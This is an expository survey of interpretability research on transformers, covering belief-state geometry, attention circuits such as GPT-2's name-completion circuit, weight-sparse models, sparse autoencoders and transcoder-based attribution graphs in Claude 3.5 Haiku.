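For example, a process might have two hidden states, A and B, and keep its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise a 0. An observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5), the probabilities of A and B, and sees a 1. The probability of being in A and emitting a 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their total of 0.55 gives about (0.73, 0.27). The process may then switch states, so the probability of A becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, and the new belief is about (0.68, 0.32). Under this belief, the next token is a 1 with probability of about 0.64.

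In general, if b is the present belief and x is the new token, the next belief is

b′ = bT(x) / (sum of the entries of bT(x)),

where the matrix T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The right-hand side contains only the present belief and the new token, which is outside input, so the belief state is an exactly closed description. The number of 1s so far is also closed, but it predicts less well because it ignores their order. After a 1 and then a 0, the probability of A is 0.40, but after a 0 and then a 1 it is 0.51.

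### Why the odds of the next token are not enough

A network trained to predict the next token can need more information than the odds of that token. In the two-state example, those odds carry the same information as the belief, but in some processes they carry less. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit.

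Anna starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0, 1, so she knows that the random bit comes next. Ben sees 1, 0. Either his 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or his 1 was the random bit and a 1 follows. Anna and Ben therefore both give even odds to 0 and 1 as the next token. If both then see a 0, Anna knows that the next token is 0, and Ben knows that it is 1.

The same odds followed by the same token led to opposite predictions, so the odds of the next token aren't closed. The belief state is closed because it keeps the difference between Anna's position and Ben's, which has no effect on the next token but determines the one after it. A recurrent network carries only its internal state from one token to the next, so it has to keep such differences to predict well. Shai and colleagues concede that the argument is less clear for a transformer, which can look back at all the earlier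 tokens.

### A fractal in the residual stream

To find out what transformers do, researchers used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating this produces a fractal of copies within copies. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs, even though the process has only three states. Researchers call the arrangement of these points the belief-state geometry.

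Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences, with a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. They then ran it on every possible input, recorded the activations a at the end of the residual stream, and used ordinary linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c.

The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The map has only 195 parameters, far fewer than the 59,049 full-length inputs. When the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

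However, in Mess3 the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the network would need this information just to predict the next token. A process that emits two random bits and then their XOR is a better test, because many of its belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of different inputs closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only loosely followed the differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented distinctions that affect only the tokens after the next one.

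In this case no single layer contained the whole geometry, so the researchers had to combine layers to recover it. That makes sense, because the last layer only has to give the probabilities of the next token, while later positions can read the rest from earlier layers. But combining layers gives the linear map more freedom than it had with Mess3. The task also doesn't require a linear representation, since a hand-built transformer predicts the XOR process perfectly without one.

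### How attention builds a belief

The update rule goes through the tokens one at a time and computes each new belief from the previous one. A transformer processes all tokens in parallel, and the end of a token's residual stream is not available at any other position. The network therefore can't take the finished belief from one token and update it at the next.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 instead starts from the belief of someone who has seen no tokens and adds a correction for each token as if it were the only one seen. Corrections from older tokens are smaller, because each further step multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. For x = 0.15, this factor is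 0.55.

In the two-state example, the factor is 0.8. Adding up the separate corrections for a run of 1s gives these values for the probability of A:

| 1s in a row | Exact belief | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The sum overshoots because each 1 counts in full even when the earlier ones have already made A likely. After four 1s, it is no longer a valid probability. In the trained networks, the activations after attention form a fractal that matches these sums rather than the true beliefs. The MLP layer then bends this fractal into the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this step, but they derived the attention pattern and the intermediate fractal from the process alone. The predicted fractal fit best when the process emitted the matching token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

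The theory also predicts when a single attention head will fail. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, because the process rarely stays in the same state. A token that is evidence for a state now is therefore evidence against that state one step later and for it again two steps later. A single attention head can't produce this alternation, since attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

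The belief update therefore correctly describes how the variables at one token relate to those at the next, but it doesn't describe the steps the network takes. A description can be closed from token to token even though the network computes from layer to layer.

### Many small beliefs in place of a large one

The size of a belief state grows exponentially with the number of processes it covers. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them needs 242 numbers (the last one follows from the rest). But if the tokens reveal nothing about how the processes are correlated, an observer can keep five separate beliefs of two numbers each, ten in total, and multiply the beliefs when necessary. Each pair of numbers is closed by itself.

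*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined the outputs of five such processes into a single token with 432 possible values, so the tokens did not show that there were five parts. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations. By the end, 11 were enough, close to the 10 expected if the network kept a separate belief about each process and far from the 135 needed for a joint belief. The parts occupied nearly perpendicular directions. The result also held in a network whose residual stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough to represent the joint belief.

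The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes exact separation impossible. If a token looks unlikely for one process, it may be noise, in which case it carries no information about the other four either. The beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated. At every noise level they tried, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first, within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, the networks stayed close to these separate beliefs. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions to capture the correlations. So a network may settle on an approximately closed set of variables by itself, where the closure error comes from the correlations it leaves out.

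Separation is also possible when the parts influence each other, as long as the tokens show what passes between them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Beliefs in feedback* for two agents that each respond to the other's last action. If the beliefs about the agents start out independent, they stay independent, but hiding one agent's actions makes them dependent. In one set of processes, this made the closed description larger. The ideal belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the average for the trained networks rose from 16 to 27.

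Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of tokens can be written as two agents in feedback, so having separate beliefs does not show that a network has discovered real agents. The split is useful only if both agents are simple, and a process may have several such splits.

### Whether the network uses its beliefs

A linear map can recover a belief that the rest of the network doesn't use, and Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they hadn't tested whether their networks use the beliefs for updating. Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether their own networks use the beliefs. They replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, left the other agent's belief alone, and compared the output with an ideal predictor's output for that combination. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between the unchanged output and the ideal one, but it didn't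 work well for every process they tried.

Their results also show why the untrained network is a necessary comparison. In one arrangement, a linear map recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and above 0.99 after it. The untrained fit was already high because the sequences were only eight tokens long and the vocabulary was tiny, so even random weights preserved most of what determines the belief.

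How researchers fit the map can also matter. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which uses the original Mess3 network as a test case, argues that probes fitted without regularization (a penalty that keeps their weights small) tend to find directions that fail intervention tests. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a test that is closer to closure: a proposed set of internal states must predict the transitions between them on new data and have specific effects on the output.

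Pretrained language models can contain a readable belief state that they don't use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave such models sequences from hidden Markov models. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a linear map recovered the correct belief with a high R², but interventions failed even when the researchers replaced the entire residual vector. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found a milder mismatch in several models, whose activations contained better predictions than their outputs did. For these models, the belief state may describe what the activations contain well but describe what the model does next poorly.

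### Text without a known source

All of these experiments used data from a process that someone could write down, which nobody can do for English. In principle, a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate any collection of text, but its belief states would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has. A language model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify what it should keep. Text also leaves out most of the circumstances that shaped it, much like the data with one agent's actions hidden, so a language model's beliefs about the source of text may not separate as neatly as those in the experiments.

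Naming the states would also be hard. The designers of Mess3 could label its three states however they liked. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data, and the theory selects a minimal one based on what its states predict, so those states may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for belief-like triangles and tetrahedra, without assuming what process generated the text. He grouped related features from one layer and kept 13 groups with a suitable shape. Groups of features can form a triangle by accident, so he checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

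Only one of the five also had support from interventions. Its corners seemed to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text, though the label for the second-person corner barely fitted its examples. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced matching text 42% of the time, but the best random group reached 36%. The group with the most consistent predictive advantage had no clear meaning. Levinson regards these results as preliminary because no dataset gives the correct belief for a passage of ordinary text.

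## Circuits: identifying simple parts first

Nobody has a source from which to derive the variables of a language model trained on ordinary text. One alternative is to start with the network's components, understand a few of them well and work upwards. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed this strategy for image networks in *Zoom In*. They compared it to biology after the invention of the microscope, when researchers began to study cells as well as whole animals. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

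Olah and colleagues take their examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One of its neurons detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and researchers can read this rule from its weights. To check their account of the neurons that detect curves, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Claims about such small circuits describe little of the whole network, but they are precise enough to refute. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about circuits.

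In his 2022 essay, Olah explains why this might work even for a huge network. Nobody can study a network's response to every possible input, but reverse engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs. They manage because the code is far shorter than a list of all inputs and outputs. For example, fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, but if each variable depends on only two others, fifty rules with four cases each describe them completely. Such rules are only possible if the memory divides into separate variables. Olah thinks this matters more than modularity, which makes a program easier to understand but wouldn't help much without coherent variables in its memory.

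### When the parts add up

A collection of well-understood parts can still fail to be a closed description, partly because the account of each part may leave out some of its inputs. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors, but they also have many weaker connections whose role is unknown. Leaving these out may hardly affect the account of a single neuron, but the omissions could add up over many neurons and layers.

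A part also needs to have the same meaning wherever the network uses it. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so "car" is still a variable but no longer corresponds to a single neuron.

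Finally, a part has to do the same job whatever the other parts are doing. Researchers usually study a circuit while holding the rest of the network fixed, but in normal use everything varies at once. This last condition turned out to be a problem for the best-known circuit in a language model.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". It measured performance by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of sentences.

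A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm. An attention head gives each token so far a weight, called its attention, and copies information from the tokens with the highest weights. The heads fall into seven classes:

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
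|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | the word before this one was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | this name has occurred before, at that position |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the same, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover heads | the final "to" | the name they attend to, usually "Mary" |
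| Negative name mover heads | the final "to" | the same names with the opposite sign, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | the final "to" | the right name, if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They took one head's activations from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted them only into the direct paths from that head to chosen later components. A large drop in the logit difference showed that those components depended on the head. The researchers first identified the three name mover heads, then the four S-inhibition heads that influence where the name movers attend, and continued backwards from there.

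The same kind of experiment tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the name "John" or the position of its first occurrence. Changing the position in their output reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as changing the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence, which is an interpretable variable, and changing it has the effect its name suggests.

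Wang and colleagues then scored the whole circuit on three criteria. One of them, faithfulness, measures how well the circuit performs when every head outside it outputs only its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is a good score for one circuit, but if a computation passed through five circuits that each kept 87% of the signal, only about half would remain.

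A circuit is complete if it and the full model still perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The performance gap between the circuit and the model was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The largest closure error can therefore be much greater than the average, even on a task this narrow.

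Minimality requires every head to contribute something. Every head did, although some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit contains only attention heads, but the MLP layers kept running in every experiment that produced these scores. Its 87% is therefore a score for 26 heads together with all the MLP layers. The model failed the task when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP layer except the first, so the circuit is missing something the task needs.

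The algorithm also predicts that the model will do worse if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by adding a sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. But when both names are repeated, the algorithm would discard them both and have nothing left to output, while the model still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time, so something outside the algorithm also affects the model's output.

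Wang and colleagues presented this early result on a small model as incomplete. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that researchers still use the task to test new methods, partly because its one-word answers are easy to score and there is an existing circuit to compare with. Later work has mostly moved from whole attention heads to smaller units, and has made people more cautious about scores like the 87%.

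### Heads that take over from other heads

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name mover heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup name mover heads, took over. Of the eight most important backup heads, four had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. Of the other four, two had copied both names equally, one had mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

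This counts against the circuit as a closed description because what a backup head does depends on whether the name movers are working. An account of the backup heads based on ordinary sentences would miss what they do once the name movers are removed. Redundancy also misleads anyone who tests parts one at a time. If two circuits do the same job in parallel and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant.

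Wang and colleagues added the backup heads to their description, but the subsets with large gaps show that it still missed some of the ways the parts stand in for one another. They guessed that this substitution comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. They also doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and thought that heads with different jobs on other text might overlap on this task.

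Another reply is to choose a coarser variable. Removing the name movers changed which heads supplied the name, but it hardly changed the total evidence for "Mary" over "John". A description that tracks this total rather than each head's contribution would have predicted the result better. If so, backup heads count against a description made of heads but give some support to approximate closure, because they reduce the effect of a disturbance much as error correction does. Showing that the total is closed would still require a rule that predicts it from earlier variables.

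### Scores that depend on the method of removal

Researchers can remove the parts outside a circuit by setting their activations to zero, to an average or to values from another input. They can replace a component's whole output (a node) or only what it sends to one later component (an edge), and they can do this at every word or only at some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

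They then retested the name circuit with different methods and got faithfulness scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%, compared with 87% in the original study. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, so the removed parts must have reduced that margin on balance. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at particular words, so removing the other edges at those words should be the fairest test. That test gave a median score well over 100%.

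A circuit's score even depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit has 2 on both. If we average first, the circuit recovers 4/5 or 80% of the model's performance. If we divide first, it recovers 50% and 200%, which averages to 125%. We can't tell from either figure that the circuit is wrong by a factor of two on both sentences. The real circuit was also faithful on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

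Miller and colleagues partly defend circuits by arguing that the method of removal helps define the task. They studied a small transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about positions. Replacing that edge's activations with those from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, but setting them to zero destroys the information. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only when removal means setting activations to zero. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but all three worked perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of removal as the search.

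The choice of method for the name task therefore depends on the question. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to account for which name. Zeros remove that information too, so the circuit also has to account for why the model outputs a name at all. The method determines what the description may treat as outside input, so a claim of closure should specify that input and the range of sentences. But this defence doesn't explain the large errors on individual sentences, which remained when the method was held constant.

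### Training a network to have small circuits

The name circuit may be messy because ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep its parts separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the idea as using many more neurons but giving each only a few dozen connections.

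The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For example, it might have to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, or decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86% with everything else fixed at its average over the training data. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code about equally well.

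The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a single neuron or one channel of a layer's input or output, much smaller than an attention head. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second records which kind it is, with a positive value for double and a negative one for single. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit can thus be described with two interpretable variables and a short rule. It did the task almost perfectly with the rest of the network fixed, and deleting circuits like it from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the corresponding tasks.

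A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A neuron-like channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its value over all the tokens so far. A second head then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues call the average "nesting depth", but this name is accurate only for lists of normal length. Two opening brackets in 80 tokens give an average of 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. As this predicts, the model makes mistakes on long nested lists. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains unmatched opening brackets.

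These mistakes are strong evidence for the description, because it predicted them on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit, and they occur in the complete network as well as in the isolated circuit. They also show how much the variable's name matters, since someone who knows it as "nesting depth" will predict its value wrongly on long lists and would avoid the error by knowing it as "the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets". Similarly capable dense models make the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

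Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They could only partly explain how the model tracks a variable's type. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 don't matter for closing strings when everything else is held at its average, but a description of the whole model would have to include them.

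The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces irrelevant activations with ones from random inputs. Gao and colleagues defend their use of averages by arguing that unnatural activations should usually make a circuit look worse, not better. They found that a test that swaps activations between matched pairs of inputs was easier to pass but gave less satisfying circuits. In one task, both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. This fits the point that the method of removal helps define the task.

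*Zoom In* suggested that even single weights are worth studying. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests this idea and reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The same weight can still contribute differently to several circuits, so an explanation of it has to hold across all of them.

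### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because modern chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but slow at picking out scattered ones. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code, although widening it can make it more capable and its circuits simpler. The team has not managed to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

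They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They hope to build understandable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in stronger ones. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Another option is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps between the activations of the two models before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and bridges so that predictions stayed good when a run started in one model and finished in the other. They could then change a variable they understood in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. When they changed the variable for the kind of quotation mark from double to single, the dense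 model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar change to a variable that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

These two results show that the dense model has directions that affect its output in the expected way, but not that it computes the answer in the same steps as the sparse model. The bridges and the sparse model were trained to fit the dense model, so it would help to know how well the same procedure works on a dense model with random weights. Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary.

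### Small circuits in ordinary models

Finding small circuits may not require retraining a model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model with hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons. Many researchers had switched from single neurons to features learned by sparse autoencoders as their units, because so many neurons have several meanings.

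Arora and colleagues studied how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributes to this difference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates and fixed the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the difference almost completely, and without them it almost disappeared. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

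Two changes of method explain why earlier work had missed this. The first was to measure neurons at an earlier point in the layer. An MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, then mixes the neurons to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed output, while Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This agrees with Olah's argument that applying a function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons, just as hardware that handles whole bytes encourages programs to store one thing per byte.

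The second change was a better way to estimate each neuron's contribution. The older method gradually changes the activations from one input's values to another's and adds up the effects, which is slow and noisy in deep networks. The newer one replaces each non-linear step with a linear approximation that is accurate for the current input, so a single backward pass gives all the estimates. Arora and colleagues used the approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

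The network's own neurons are better suited to closure than learned features, which reproduce the activations only approximately and leave an error term that nobody can interpret. But 200 neurons is still a long list for one point of grammar, and a neuron that matters for agreement may do something else in other text. The test also left the attention heads running, just as the test of the name circuit left the MLP layers running. Each circuit is therefore a closed description of its task only if the components left running count as outside input.

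Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer. This finding comes closer to showing closure than the one from the agreement task, because it identifies an intermediate variable in the computation and not just a set of parts that affect the result.

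### Splitting the weights

The circuits described so far consist of heads, neurons or channels that the architecture already provides. Parameter decomposition instead looks for parts in the weights. Gao and colleagues mention two such methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. Both write a network's weights as a sum of simple components and are designed so that as few components as possible matter on any one input. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also splits weights to find circuits.

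A layer with two inputs and two outputs illustrates the idea. Suppose the first output is 2x + y and the second is x + 2y. All four weights are nonzero, so no connection looks unimportant. But we can write the layer as the sum of two components:

| Component | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5x + 1.5y | 1.5x + 1.5y |
| B | 0.5x − 0.5y | −0.5x + 0.5y |

Component A responds only to the sum of the inputs and B only to their difference. On the input (1, 1), A gives (3, 3), which is the layer's whole output, and B gives (0, 0). On (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) and B gives (1, −1). If a network mostly received inputs of these two kinds, one could study each component alone as a separate mechanism, even though both use all four connections. On an input such as (1, 0), both components contribute, so the decomposition does not simplify the analysis.

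If the components add up exactly to the original weights, the full decomposition leaves nothing out, unlike a circuit cut out of the network. The closure error then comes from the components one ignores on a particular input. An exact sum is easy to achieve, because any matrix can be split in countless ways, but most of the resulting components would mean nothing to a person. It is harder to find a split in which few components matter at a time and each has a function that someone can name. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats finding such a split for dense models as an open problem, and uses sparse models in the meantime because their individual weights are already readable.

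## Sparse features in large language models

A network's attention heads, neurons and weights need not correspond to concepts. The most direct attempt to find named variables in large models has therefore been to learn them from the activations. If a layer holds its features in superposition, with only a few active at once, an algorithm should be able to recover their directions.

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero. Its decoder has a direction for each number, and adds up these directions in the amounts given by f to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

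‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty. In some versions, S(f) is the number of non-zero entries in f, so using a feature on an input lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

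Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A simple encoder measures the layer's activation vector x along each direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, then x is (2, 0) and the measurements are 2, −1 and −1. The encoder keeps only the 2, and the reconstruction is exact. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, then x is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder outputs 0.5 for each. The reconstruction is then only half as long as x, so the method works best when features are rarely active together.

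### From variables to a rule

An autoencoder supplies the map φ from activations to variables but does not model what the network does with them next, whereas a transcoder does. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct activations, from transcoders, which imitate the input-output behaviour of an MLP layer. A transcoder reads the layer's input, computes a sparse list of features and uses them to predict the layer's output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calls it a "functional substitute" for the layer.

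This also gives researchers part of the rule G. Each feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and features in later layers are computed from that stream. A feature's direct effect on a later one is therefore its activation times a fixed weight, which measures how well its decoder direction lines up with the later feature's encoder direction.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared transcoder features with neurons in one MLP layer by keeping the k features or neurons that varied most and setting the rest to zero. For k below 24, the features preserved more of the model's performance on the task tested than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all tokens about equally, made performance drop sharply, so a longer list of features can describe the model less accurately than a shorter one.

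### A replacement for every MLP layer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to whole models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. On a typical token, about 88 features were active in the small model and 235 in Haiku. The normalized reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

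Substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model that keeps the original's attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Errors build up from layer to layer, because a mistake in one layer gives the next an input unlike those the transcoder was trained on.

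To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization factors (which rescale the residual stream) and MLP outputs. They hold the first two fixed and, at every layer and token, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model therefore reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

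This exact match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with no features would also match exactly, because the correction would then be the whole MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrections are valid only for the prompt they come from.

The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely outputs. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. Because attention and normalization are fixed, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature might receive 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and 1 from an error node. If its threshold is 4, the total of 6 makes it active, but without the contribution from "Texas" it would receive 3 and stay off.

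Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Researchers then group by hand the features with similar roles into supernodes. In Jenner's terms, pruning takes a subset and grouping takes a quotient, so the method uses both search strategies.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

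The graph shows both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two paths meet at "say Austin". The shortcut links "Dallas" to the answer without going through "Texas", so a description in which Dallas affects the answer only through the state would have some closure error, even on this prompt.

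Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

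The last experiment resembles an interchange intervention on a variable called "the state in question". It is good evidence that Haiku uses such a variable, but it is weaker than an exact swap. Lindsey and colleagues push features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may put the model in a condition it never reaches by itself. Some swaps also needed a stronger push than others, especially when the new place wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the intervention method automatically makes some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph, so they rely mostly on changes in the output.

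Other models seem to take the same steps. *ADAG* (2026) notes that the neuron circuits Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are very similar to those in Haiku.

### Error nodes

Error nodes make closure error visible. They influence other nodes but receive no influence themselves, so nobody can trace the source of their contributions or interpret them.

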